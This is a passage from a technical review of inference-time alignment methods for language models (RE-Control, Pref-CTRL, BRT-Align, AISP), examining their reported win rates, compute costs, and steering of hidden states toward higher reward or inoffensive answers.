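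GPT-4's judgments may reflect improvements that the reward model doesn't detect, or some side effect of the edits. Steering with random vectors of the same length as RE-Control's would help distinguish these explanations. If the random vectors also raised the win rate, the gain would depend little on the value function's predictions.

A higher average reward is weak evidence of better answers in any case. Kong and colleagues trained the value function to predict this reward, and chose the step size and number of updates partly by the reward on validation prompts. The validation prompts were separate from the test prompts, so the test data did not leak into the tuning. Still, a method that aims at a score in both training and tuning ought to raise that score. The win rate played no part in either step, which makes it the most informative of the four measures. (A later section covers what happens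 to the reward and the text at other step sizes.)

Kong and colleagues seem to have added the SHP experiments during peer review, since an earlier version of the paper reports improvements for only two settings. According to a footnote in the published version, they used a different public reward model when responding to reviewers. They later found it unreliable and switched to UltraRM-13B.

Replacing an unreliable reward model was the right decision, but the footnote omits the first model's name, what was wrong with it and how the results changed. Because the value function learns from the reward model, the SHP win rates could have been quite different with another reward model, even though GPT-4 judged the answers.

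### Comparison with PPO and DPO

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with PPO and DPO fine-tuning, using Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. They did the fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This takes much less memory than updating all the weights.

| Method | Diversity | Coherence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
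| Base model | 0.816 | 0.568 | 5.894 |
| DPO with LoRA | 0.807 | 0.567 | 6.048 |
| PPO with LoRA | 0.815 | 0.559 | 6.089 |
| RE-Control | 0.824 | 0.579 | 6.214 |

RE-Control has the highest value in every column, but the differences are small. Its lead in reward corresponds to a 53% chance that a person would prefer its answer to PPO's and a 54% chance that they would prefer it to DPO's. According to an earlier version of the paper, RE-Control also had a higher GPT-4 win rate than both.

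The reward comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because DPO never uses the reward model, while PPO and RE-Control both train on its scores. PPO had a smaller disadvantage. Its training allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, but the test stopped them at 128, so some of what it learned about longer answers may not have helped.

The fine-tuned models may also have had room to improve. Kong and colleagues list one configuration for each method and do not describe a search for better settings. DPO trained for at most 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, about one pass through the data. Both methods used LoRA matrices of rank 8, which limits how much training can change the model. The results support the published paper's claim that RE-Control is a competitive alternative to LoRA-based fine-tuning, but they do not show how it compares with full fine-tuning or a carefully tuned LoRA run.

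Kong and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for users who need fast answers. *Pref-CTRL* re-tested RE-Control in 2026. The section on preference pairs covers those results and a later comparison with DPO.

### Harmful questions from another dataset

Kong and colleagues tested whether the steering carries over to unfamiliar prompts using HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. They kept the value function trained on HH-RLHF and added prompting to each method they compared. HarmfulQA has no reference answers, so GPT-4 compared each answer with the base model's instead. These win rates can't be compared directly with the ones above.

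RE-Control with prompting had the highest win rate for both Vicuna and Falcon. The paper presents the results only as a bar chart, without exact figures or error bars.

The researchers left out the average reward because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. The value function learned from that reward model's scores, so it could have had the same problem. It is encouraging that the steering still helped. However, the new data differed only moderately from the training data. HH-RLHF also covers harmlessness, so the value function had already seen answers to harmful requests during training.

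HarmfulQA cannot show whether steering makes a model too cautious, because every test question is harmful and a model that refused everything could also do well. Testing for this would require harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

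## What the steering costs in time, memory and data

RE-Control requires a one-off collection of answers, rewards and hidden states to train the value network, then extra computation for every token the steered model generates. Kong and colleagues report how many hours the steered generation takes, but the resources needed for the one-off stage have to be estimated from their settings.

### Preparing the value function

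The network needs one pre-logit state for every token of every training answer. In half precision each number takes two bytes, so the states from Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF take up to

$$161{,}000 \times 128 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 169 \text{ GB}$$

For the 349,000 SHP prompts, storage totals about 366 GB. Answers that end before 128 tokens reduce both figures. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) counts this storage and the training time as a drawback of RE-Control and proposes a method that needs neither.

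A few hundred gigabytes fit on an ordinary disk. Storing the cache as well would be much harder, because one token's keys and values take 64 times as much space as its pre-logit state. The cache for the HH-RLHF answers alone, without the prompts, would take about 11 terabytes. A developer could instead store only the text and recompute the states during training, but the base model would have to process every answer 100 times, once for each pass through the data.

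Producing the data also takes a lot of computation. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion. If a prompt and its answer together average 250 tokens, Vicuna needs about $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations to answer all the HH-RLHF prompts, and the reward model, which is the same size, needs the same number to score the answers. Training the value network adds about $4 \times 10^{17}$. The network is 200 times smaller than Vicuna, but it processes every state 100 times, with a backward pass each time. The total is about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

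SHP has twice as many prompts. Its reward model has 13 billion parameters, so scoring the answers takes nearly twice as much compute as writing them. The base models answered the 1,000 SHP test prompts in 0.13 hours, and at that speed 349,000 answers would take about 45 hours. Kong and colleagues did not vary the number of training prompts, so it is unclear whether a much smaller set would work as well.

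### The extra work at each token

Each gradient step runs the value network forward, then backward to find how the prediction depends on the input. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, a ratio that *InfAlign* (2024) also uses in its cost estimates. Half of those operations compute gradients for the weights. RE-Control doesn't need them, so a step costs about as much as two forward passes. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, with 30 steps per token and 34 million weights, this gives

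$$30 \times 2 \times 2 \times 34 \text{ million} \approx 4 \text{ billion operations per token}$$

or 29% of the 14 billion that the base model needs. The next table compares such estimates with the hours that Kong and colleagues measured. The two-layer value networks in the last three rows have about half as many weights.

| Setting | Steps per token | Extra operations per token (estimate) | Increase in operations | Base model, hours | RE-Control, hours | Increase in time |
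|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | 30 | 4 billion | 29% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Falcon, HH-RLHF | 200 | 15 billion | 106% | 0.67 | 1.93 | 188% |
| Vicuna, SHP | 50 | 3.4 billion | 24% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Llama3, SHP | 30 | 2 billion | 13% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |

Running time rose by a larger proportion than the arithmetic in every setting. One likely reason is that the steps are tiny and must run one after another, so the processor spends much of its time starting operations. Some of the overhead also seems not to depend on the number of steps. On SHP, Vicuna took 50 steps per token and Llama3 took 30, but each run took 0.08 hours longer than its base model.

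The measurements are also somewhat noisy. On Falcon, decoding with the static vector took 0.56 hours, less than the base model's 0.67, even though the vector adds work at every token, possibly because the answers were shorter. The SHP times are so short that, given rounding, the true increase could be anywhere between about 50% and 70%.

The table shows that RE-Control takes 42% to 188% more hours than the base model at a batch size of 32, when the model answers 32 prompts at once. That increase matters to anyone who pays for the computation, though Kong and colleagues write that the gap becomes negligible at this batch size. They refer to a chart whose axis extends to 40 hours to fit controlled decoding, which makes a gap of 15 minutes barely visible.

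Batching reduces the hours that steering adds, because the processor reads each weight from memory once per batch instead of once per prompt. It speeds up the base model for the same reason, so the percentage increase in time may not fall.

Memory is a much smaller concern. The larger value network takes about 67 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for Vicuna's weights. ARGS, by contrast, has to keep a full reward model in memory during generation.

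### How much slower controlled decoding is

Kong and colleagues say controlled decoding is 20 times slower than RE-Control, but their measurements show a larger gap. Without prompting, controlled decoding with a prefix scorer took 25 to 67 times as long as RE-Control, depending on the setting. ARGS took 56 times as long on HH-RLHF and 106 times as long on SHP.

Much of this gap comes from the software. The ARGS program cannot process prompts in batches, so it ran them one at a time, while RE-Control ran 32 at once. Kong and colleagues used the same program for the prefix-scorer version, so that version presumably had the same limitation.

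The prefix scorer uses about 8 times as much arithmetic as RE-Control, a much smaller gap than the factor of 38 between their measured times. To score ten candidate tokens, it runs the base model ten times to compute the hidden state that follows each one. With Vicuna, this takes about 140 billion operations per generated token. RE-Control uses about 18 billion on HH-RLHF, including the base model's pass.

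Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control and ARGS without batching, using Vicuna on HH-RLHF. They varied the number of gradient steps for RE-Control and candidate tokens for ARGS, then plotted win rate against computing time. At about 155 minutes, RE-Control's win rate was 75% and ARGS's was 62%. If GPT-4 judged 300 prompts here too, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

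This is better evidence of efficiency than the factor of 20. ARGS reached 72.3% in the main experiment with ten candidates, so the time limit probably left it with only a few candidates per token. Kong and colleagues do not say how many prompts the 155 minutes covered, so we can't calculate the time per answer. A batched version of ARGS might also narrow the gap, since nothing in the method rules out batching. RE-Control can't keep improving with more time, because its win rate eventually falls as the number of steps grows.

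### When fine-tuning is cheaper

Fine-tuning costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. Let $F$ be the cost of fine-tuning, $C$ the cost of preparing the value function, and $e$ the extra cost of steering one answer. Fine-tuning is cheaper overall once the number of answers exceeds

$$\frac{F - C}{e}$$

Kong and colleagues do not report training times, but their settings allow a rough estimate for DPO. Their run used up to 160,000 pairs of answers, or 80 million tokens at 250 tokens per text. Every token passes forward through two models and backward through one. With LoRA the original weights are frozen, so the backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass. This gives

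$$F \approx 3 \times 14 \text{ billion} \times 80 \text{ million} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

For Vicuna, $C$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ and steering a 128-token answer takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$, so DPO uses less total compute after three to four million answers. A service that gives 100,000 answers a day would reach that number in five or six weeks. Falcon takes 200 steps per token, which lowers the number to about one million answers.

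These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Steering took more time than its arithmetic suggests, which favours fine-tuning, but repeated DPO runs to find good settings would favour RE-Control. PPO would need more compute than DPO because it samples constantly.

If a developer wants to try many different rewards, RE-Control takes less computation to train for each new one than DPO does. Its training answers come from the unsteered base model, so it can reuse them and their stored states. Only the scoring and the value network's training have to be repeated, which takes about $10^{18}$ operations per reward, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ for another DPO run. If few people use each version, the extra computation needed to steer each answer may never add up to the amount saved in training.

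Fine-tuning two matrices in each layer of Vicuna with LoRA at rank 8 adds only about 4 million weights, far fewer than the value network has. The developer can merge these into the original weights, so the fine-tuned model generates text as fast as the original.

Sampling several complete answers takes more computation per query than RE-Control. According to *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), the settings of some sampling methods multiply the computation for every query by a fixed amount. In a test by Kanai and colleagues, best-of-N with 32 answers from Llama3-8B took 7.7 seconds per prompt. RE-Control took 0.21 hours for 1,000 prompts, or about 0.8 seconds each, though on different hardware.

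### Steering only at uncertain tokens

RE-Control computes an edit at every token, even when the base model gives one token nearly all the probability. In those cases, the exact gradient of the expected reward is close to zero, so skipping the edit would save computation and lose little reward.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested selective steering with a form of controlled decoding. Their method reweights the ten most likely tokens by predicted reward and does not edit hidden states. It steers only when the entropy of the next-token distribution,

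$$E_t = -\sum_i p_t(i)\,\log p_t(i)$$

exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how undecided the model is. It is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, and 0.10 if one token has a probability of 98% and another has 2%. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, so the method would steer in the first case but not in the second.

For nearly all the models, quality peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens did not improve the answers further and sometimes made them worse. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, so the benefit does not come only from steering fewer tokens. Steering only the first tokens of an answer was competitive on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens cluster near the start, but not on ordinary instructions.

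Most of these results use a reward model as the judge, but a smaller check, in which GPT-4o rated 100 answers per setting from 1 to 10, gave similar results. For Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions, the average was 7.17 without steering, 7.18 with steering at every token and 7.69 with selective steering. On harmful requests, the averages were 6.63, 9.56 and 9.34, respectively.

The savings are large because the value model is as big as the base model. Scoring ten candidates adds about ten forward passes per token, and steering only 20% of tokens reduces the average to about two. Hu and colleagues also measured running times, but their baseline was best-of-N alone, not steering at every token. Combining selective steering with best-of-N cut the sampling time for Qwen3-4B from 85 to 9 seconds at matched quality. It also raised memory use from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes, because both models have to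 be loaded.

Editing fewer tokens would help RE-Control less because its value network is so small. Editing one token in five would reduce the extra arithmetic from 29% to about 6% for Vicuna on HH-RLHF, and from 106% to about 21% for Falcon. With large batches, this might save little time. If each of 32 answers independently has a 20% chance of needing an edit at a given step, the chance that none of them does is $0.8^{32}$, or less than 0.1%. The program would therefore have to run the gradient loop at almost every step, and the loop probably takes nearly as long for six answers as for 32. Someone who runs one prompt at a time would benefit much more.

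Hu and colleagues mention hidden-state steering only as a possible extension, so their results do not show whether entropy would pick the right tokens to steer in RE-Control. They also caution that some low-entropy tokens have a large effect on what follows. For example, a model might be almost certain to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", and the entropy rule would not steer that token.

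## Training the value function on preference pairs and safety constraints

RE-Control's value function learns from reward scores, not directly from the preference pairs in HH-RLHF and SHP. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi) trains the same small network on both the scores and the pairs, and keeps the same gradient ascent at each token.

### Two additional losses

The frozen base model reads the preferred and the rejected answer from the dataset, and the researchers take the last pre-logit state of each, $s^{\text{pref}}$ and $s^{\text{rej}}$. Let $s_N$ be the last state of the answer that the base model wrote itself. The network then minimises

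$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}} \;-\; \log\sigma\big(V_\phi(s^{\text{pref}}) - V_\phi(s^{\text{rej}})\big) \;+\; \big(V_\phi(s_N) - V_\phi(s^{\text{pref}})\big)^2$$

The first term is RE-Control's Bellman loss. The second, the margin loss, is the formula used to train reward models, applied here to the value network. It is 0.69 if the two answers have equal values, 0.13 if the preferred answer's value is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

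The Bellman loss alone does not compare answers to the same prompt, so a network can reduce it considerably by learning which prompts tend to earn high rewards. That knowledge does not help with steering. It does not reduce the margin loss either, because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt. The margin loss falls below 0.69 only if the network scores the two answers differently.

Using only the last states makes sense because the value of a finished answer is its reward, whoever wrote it. The value of a partial answer depends on how the base model would finish it, which an ending written by a person doesn't show.

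The margin loss has two weaknesses. It always falls as the gap between the two values widens, so training keeps pushing them apart. It also depends only on the gap, so both values could drift up or down together without changing the loss. The third term, the regulariser, keeps the preferred answer's value close to the value of the base model's answer, which the Bellman loss ties to an actual reward.

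Suppose the base model's answer has a reward of −3. If the network could set each value freely, it would minimise the three terms by putting the base model's answer and the preferred answer at −3 and the rejected answer far below. It would learn that the rejected answer is worse than the other two, but not that the preferred answer is better than the base model's. Ashrafi and colleagues intend the regulariser to prevent overoptimisation, and it may do so by limiting how much predicted reward steering can gain from imitating the preferred answers. But the preferred answer is sometimes much better than the base model's, and the regulariser then trains the network to give both the same value.

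### Results with three judges

*Pref-CTRL* tests its method on Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, using 1,000 test prompts from each dataset. UltraRM supplied the rewards, and answers were limited to 256 tokens. Three language models compared each answer with the dataset's preferred one: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The baselines were RE-Control, run from its published code, and the same models fine-tuned with DPO.

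| Setting | Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | RE-Control | 66.8 | 66.7 | 53.5 | −2.652 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 73.5 | 70.0 | 53.7 | −2.454 |
| | DPO | 71.8 | 70.7 | 56.3 | −2.342 |
| SHP, Hermes | RE-Control | 79.8 | 74.8 | 60.9 | −2.303 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 80.4 | 76.4 | 61.4 | −2.166 |
| | DPO | 83.5 | 79.1 | 65.8 | −2.153 |
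| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | RE-Control | 81.9 | 85.4 | 73.3 | −5.408 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 82.9 | 85.6 | 74.6 | −5.288 |
| | DPO | 85.1 | 89.0 | 81.2 | −5.591 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | RE-Control | 85.5 | 84.0 | 73.1 | −4.321 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 | −4.268 |
| | DPO | 86.8 | 78.7 | 75.8 | −4.297 |

Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve win-rate comparisons, but usually by very little. The only large gains were on SHP with Vicuna, where the win rate rose by 6.7 points with Llama as the judge and by 3.3 points with DeepSeek. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rate for the same answers showed almost no change, and the average gain over the four settings was 0.6 points.

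Ashrafi and colleagues mark eleven of the twelve gains as statistically significant, using a paired bootstrap test, which randomly resamples the prompts and measures how often the advantage disappears. If the test counted wins, the smallest gains can't be significant. A rise from 53.5% to 53.7% is two extra wins in 1,000. Even if the methods' results differed on only those two prompts, 13.5% of resamples would miss both and show no advantage, well above the 5% threshold. The researchers may have tested something else, such as the judges' scores from 1 to 10.

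Each of the two new losses seems to work well only with the other. With the margin loss alone, Vicuna's win rate on SHP, as judged by GPT-5.1, fell to 50.2%, below RE-Control's 53.5%. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, all three judges rated the margin-only version below RE-Control, although its average reward was higher. This fits the researchers' explanation that the margin loss can cause overoptimisation. They tested the regulariser alone only on SHP with Vicuna, where the average reward dropped to −2.884 and two of the three judges gave lower win rates than for RE-Control. That isn't surprising, because the regulariser on its own adds no information about which answer people preferred.

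The researchers also tested the trained value functions on unfamiliar prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions about harmful topics, Pref-CTRL's win rate was two points higher than RE-Control's with either value function and either judge. On Nectar, a collection of ranked answers from many models, it was ahead by 1.7 and 2 points. The PKU win rates are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 test prompts, not the 1,000 that the paper describes. If so, each two-point lead on PKU amounts to two answers. The Nectar figures are consistent with 300 prompts. Pref-CTRL led in every comparison, but the leads are too small to establish that it carries over better to unfamiliar prompts.

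On HH-RLHF with Hermes, Ashrafi and colleagues added two more baselines, best-of-N and Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). They don't report N. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes CAST as switching steering on according to the input's activations.

| Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
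| Pref-CTRL | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 |

Only the DeepSeek judge showed a clear difference, putting Pref-CTRL more than four points ahead of both CAST and best-of-N. The other two judges put CAST slightly ahead of Pref-CTRL and best-of-N slightly behind it. We can't conclude much from the best-of-N comparison without knowing N, because best-of-2 and best-of-64 are baselines of very different strength.

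### DPO against RE-Control, tested again

These experiments also test RE-Control independently, with less favourable results than the original experiments. DPO had a higher win rate than RE-Control in eleven of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the largest gap was on HH-RLHF with Vicuna, where DPO scored 81.2% and RE-Control 73.3%. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Pref-CTRL narrowed the gap but still had a lower win rate than DPO in ten of the twelve comparisons.

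DPO did worse on some measures. With DeepSeek as the judge, it was 5.3 points behind RE-Control on HH-RLHF with Hermes. Its average reward was lower on HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the setting where it had its biggest lead with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Its answers were also a little more repetitive in three of the four settings.

In 2024, RE-Control had outperformed DPO on Vicuna and HH-RLHF. The most obvious difference in setup is DPO's learning rate, which was $10^{-6}$ for Kong and colleagues and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in *Pref-CTRL*. The number of steps, the pairs per step, the LoRA rank and $\beta$ were the same. Because its learning rate was five times lower, the 2024 DPO model may have finished training well below the performance DPO can reach.

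Ashrafi and colleagues also changed RE-Control's settings, using 100 gradient steps of size 0.5 on HH-RLHF where Kong and colleagues had used 30 of the same size for Vicuna. They chose these settings from preliminary validation results and applied them to both methods. They later found that Pref-CTRL's reward on Hermes peaked at these values, but they report no separate search for RE-Control. RE-Control's value function has different gradients, so its best settings could differ, and part of Pref-CTRL's small lead might come from tuning.

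The new tests also doubled the maximum answer length and used a different reward model on HH-RLHF. Longer answers may suit DPO, which learns from complete answers, while giving steering more tokens in which errors can occur. The change of judge is a weaker explanation, because all three new judges preferred DPO on Vicuna. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the learning rate is still a likely but unproven cause.

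The re-test doesn't settle RE-Control's main claim, because Ashrafi and colleagues report no results for the unsteered base models, and without them we can't tell how much steering improved the answers. DPO also doesn't always beat hidden-state methods. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* cites PaLRS, which computes steering vectors from preference pairs without training and reportedly matched or beat DPO on mathematics and code.

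### The worst outcome instead of the average

A partial answer can have a good expected reward even if it occasionally leads to a harmful response. Suppose that after some partial answer, the base model continues politely 90% of the time, with a safety score of 0.4, and insults the user 10% of the time, with a score of −0.3. The expected score is 0.33, so a value function like RE-Control's would rate this state as good, even though the worst outcome the model can reach from it scores −0.3.

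Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, build a value function around the worst outcome. They borrow from reachability analysis, which engineers use to find the states from which a robot or a self-driving car will end up in a failure. Their safety score is $\ell_t = 0.5 - c_t$, where $c_t$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. A score of zero or less counts as a failure. The value of a state is the lowest score from that point to the end:

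$$V(z_t) = \min(\ell_t, \ell_{t+1}, \dots, \ell_T) = \min\big(\ell_t,\; V(z_{t+1})\big)$$

The right-hand side is a Bellman equation with a minimum in place of an average. If four successive scores are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, the values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. A value function that predicts only the final score would give 0.3 at all four tokens and miss the offensive content at the third. The states with a value of zero or less form the "backward reachable tube", from which the model will fail unless something intervenes.

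Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, so every state has exactly one continuation, and "worst case" means the minimum over the moments in that continuation, not over the different texts the model might write. In the example with the insult, if greedy decoding follows the polite continuation, the value is 0.4 and the method does not flag the state. Sampling from the same model would still produce the insult one time in ten.

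In training, Karnik and Bansal blend in a little of the current score:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell_t + \gamma \min\big(\ell_t, V(z_{t+1})\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

This limits how far ahead the value can indicate a failure. If the current score is 0.4 and stays there until a failure of −0.2 arrives $k$ tokens later, the value is $0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.99^k$, which is positive whenever the failure is more than 40 tokens away.

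### From an alarm to an edit

RE-Control edits every token, whereas this method, called BRT-Align, edits only when the value falls to a threshold $\kappa$ or below:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \kappa \\ \arg\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le R}\; V(z_t + \epsilon) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The state $z_t$ is the newest token's activation at layer 20, not the pre-logit state, so an edit also affects the cache. The method approximates the maximum by sampling random vectors $\epsilon$ of length up to $R$ and keeping the one with the highest predicted value. This requires no gradients, and Karnik and Bansal report that the method generates answers two to four times faster on average than the gradient-based methods they tested.

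They call the method "least restrictive" because it leaves states above the threshold alone. The edits it does make are large. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose a radius of $R = 100$, although the longest layer-20 activation they measured for that model was 80. Random search needs long vectors because the activations have so many dimensions. Llama2-7b's activations have 4,096, so a random vector of length 120, the radius chosen for that model, typically moves the state only about 2 units along any given direction. The rest of the movement is in directions unrelated to safety.

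### Detecting and steering offensive answers

Karnik and Bansal trained two versions on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content. One uses the equation with the minimum. The other is simpler and regresses directly on the outcome, using the final score $\ell_T$ as the target for every state. They adapted RE-Control to the same safety score and layer.

When used as detectors on Llama2-7b, the minimum version correctly classified 98% of the offensive answers and 75% of the harmless ones, while the final-score version correctly classified 96% and 84%. RE-Control's value function correctly classified every harmless answer but almost none of the offensive ones.

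That failure probably comes from how RE-Control's value function was trained, not from the expected reward. Under greedy decoding an answer has only one possible outcome, so RE-Control's value function and the final-score version have the same correct values, but only the final-score version learned them. RE-Control's network relies on bootstrapping during training. The minimum version bootstraps too, but Karnik and Bansal started it from the final-score version's trained weights and phased in the bootstrapped targets. They do not report doing the same for RE-Control.

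About 14% of Llama2-7b's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the minimum version's detection rates hold for these answers, including its flagging of a quarter of harmless ones, roughly six in ten of its alarms would be false.

Depending on the model, the minimum version's first correct alarm came between the 7th and 12th token on average, and the final-score version's between the 10th and 29th. Alarms this early may reflect a provocative prompt more than a prediction about the answer. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether readings of a model's internal states identify harmful actions in advance or merely describe the situation, and they report three negative results. They used other methods and models, so their results don't refute BRT-Align, but comparing it with a classifier that reads only the prompt would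 be a useful check.

To test steering, Karnik and Bansal used prompts that led to offensive answers without it. The table shows the percentage of answers that became inoffensive, averaged over three datasets and five training runs. For two of the methods, it also shows the coherence between prompt and answer.

| Model | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final score | BRT-Align, minimum | Coherence, RE-Control | Coherence, minimum |
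|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 0.564 | 0.466 |
| Llama2-7b | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 0.602 | 0.523 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 0.558 | 0.416 |
| Falcon-7B | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 0.528 | 0.487 |

Both versions of BRT-Align beat RE-Control on every model, but the minimum contributed much less than the headline comparison suggests. It added 25 points on Falcon but only 0.1 to 6.4 points on the other four models, where the simpler version was already far ahead of RE-Control.

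RE-Control's results varied widely between training runs. On Llama2-7b, the standard deviation was 26 points, so a single run could have made the method look much better or worse than it is. The original RE-Control experiments give only one result for each setting, so they don't show this variation. RE-Control's best step size and number of updates for Llama2-7b, 10 and 200, were also the largest values in the search, so a wider search might have found better ones. Steps this large are expected because the score stays between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes its gradients small.

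On the full mix of prompts the gains are modest, because most answers were already inoffensive without steering. In a single training run with Qwen2-1.5B, 92.0% of answers were inoffensive without steering, 93.2% with RE-Control and 96.8% with the minimum version. If the minimum version had repaired 85% of the offensive answers and left the others unchanged, the share would have been close to 99%. The lower result suggests that steering made some inoffensive answers offensive, although the two tests used different sets of training runs.

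The classifier that scored these answers also supplied the training targets, and it detects only offensive language. In one example, Llama2-7b's unsteered text describes a sexual assault, and the steered text is a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. The steered text counts as a success because it is inoffensive, though it makes no sense. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that some models lose coherence when steered, and that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks would need other classifiers.

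## Finding the control input without a learned value function

RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and BRT-Align all train a network to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out. A method that can finish the answer doesn't need this prediction, because the reward model can score the actual text. Kanai and colleagues used this idea in adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), first released in October 2025. Like RE-Control, AISP adds control inputs to the pre-logit state, but it finds them by trial and error on each prompt.

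### Averaging noise by reward

AISP keeps one vector $\hat u_t$ for each position in the answer, and all of these vectors start at zero. In every round it draws $n$ sets of noisy inputs centred on them,

$$v_t^i \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat u_t,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

and writes one answer with each set, adding $v_t^i$ to $o_t$ at position $t$. The model always outputs the most likely token, so all the variety comes from the noise. The reward model scores the finished answers, and each vector becomes a weighted average of the noise at its position:

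$$\hat u_t \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, v_t^i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\lambda - c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\lambda - c_j)}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1-\rho}{\sigma^2} \sum_t \hat u_t \cdot v_t^i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour high rewards, and $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1. After $\kappa$ rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring of all $n\kappa$ answers.

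Take the toy model with rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1) and the state (1, 0). Let the answer be a single token, with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others, and let $\lambda = 0.5$. In the first round $\hat u$ is zero, so every $c_i$ is zero too. Three samples might give:

| Noise | Edited state | Token | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.5) | (1.2, −0.5) | A | 0 | 0.107 |
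| (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | B | 1 | 0.787 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.6) | A | 0 | 0.107 |

The weighted average, (−0.41, 0.64), moves the state to (0.59, 0.64), where B is already the most likely token. The next round explores around that point.

From the second round on, the term $c_i$ gives long pushes less weight. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, and two new samples, (−0.5, 0.6) and (−0.9, 1.2), both produce B. Their rewards are equal, but the shorter one gets three times the weight.

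In a real model this term would far outweigh the reward, because it sums over 128 positions with 4,096 numbers each. If $\rho$ were 0, chance alone would give the $c_i$ a standard deviation of at least 128 after one round with 32 samples, while rewards a few points apart differ by only about ten after division by $\lambda = 0.3$. Kanai and colleagues chose values of $\rho$ between 0.999 and 0.99999, which reduce that standard deviation to about 0.13 or less at this stage. But the penalty then measures distance from a point very close to the current vectors rather than from the base model, so the search can drift a long way over many rounds.

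At $\lambda = 0.3$, an answer whose reward is one point higher than another's gets 28 times the weight. Each round therefore nearly copies the noise that produced its best answer. An exact copy would reproduce that answer, and adding fresh noise to it produces variations.

Averaging works less well when two good answers share little wording, because the averaged noise may produce neither. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that AISP needs more samples when a single Gaussian fits the best inputs poorly. Unlike RE-Control's inputs, AISP's vectors also cannot adjust to the tokens already written.

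### Path-integral control and the best-of-N limit

AISP adapts model predictive path integral control, which Williams and colleagues developed for problems such as autonomous driving. Their controller simulates many noisy sequences of steering commands and averages them, weighting each sequence by the exponential of its path's negative cost. The term "path integral" refers to this averaging over random paths. The controller carries out the first command of the average, then plans again from the new position.

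The theory applies the KL-regularised objective to the distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ of the noise instead of the distribution of texts. The reference is Gaussian noise centred on zero instead of the base model. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is a Gaussian with the same variance and means $u_t$, the divergence is $\sum_t \|u_t\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the penalty is proportional to the squared length of the means, as in RE-Control's objective. If $\mathbb{Q}$ can be any distribution, the optimum has the same form as $\pi^*$, but over noise paths instead of answers. The Gaussian closest to that optimum has the same mean. AISP estimates this mean from samples, and the weights correct for drawing them around $\hat u$ instead of zero. The calculation only uses the rewards of finished answers, so no step needs the value of a partial answer.

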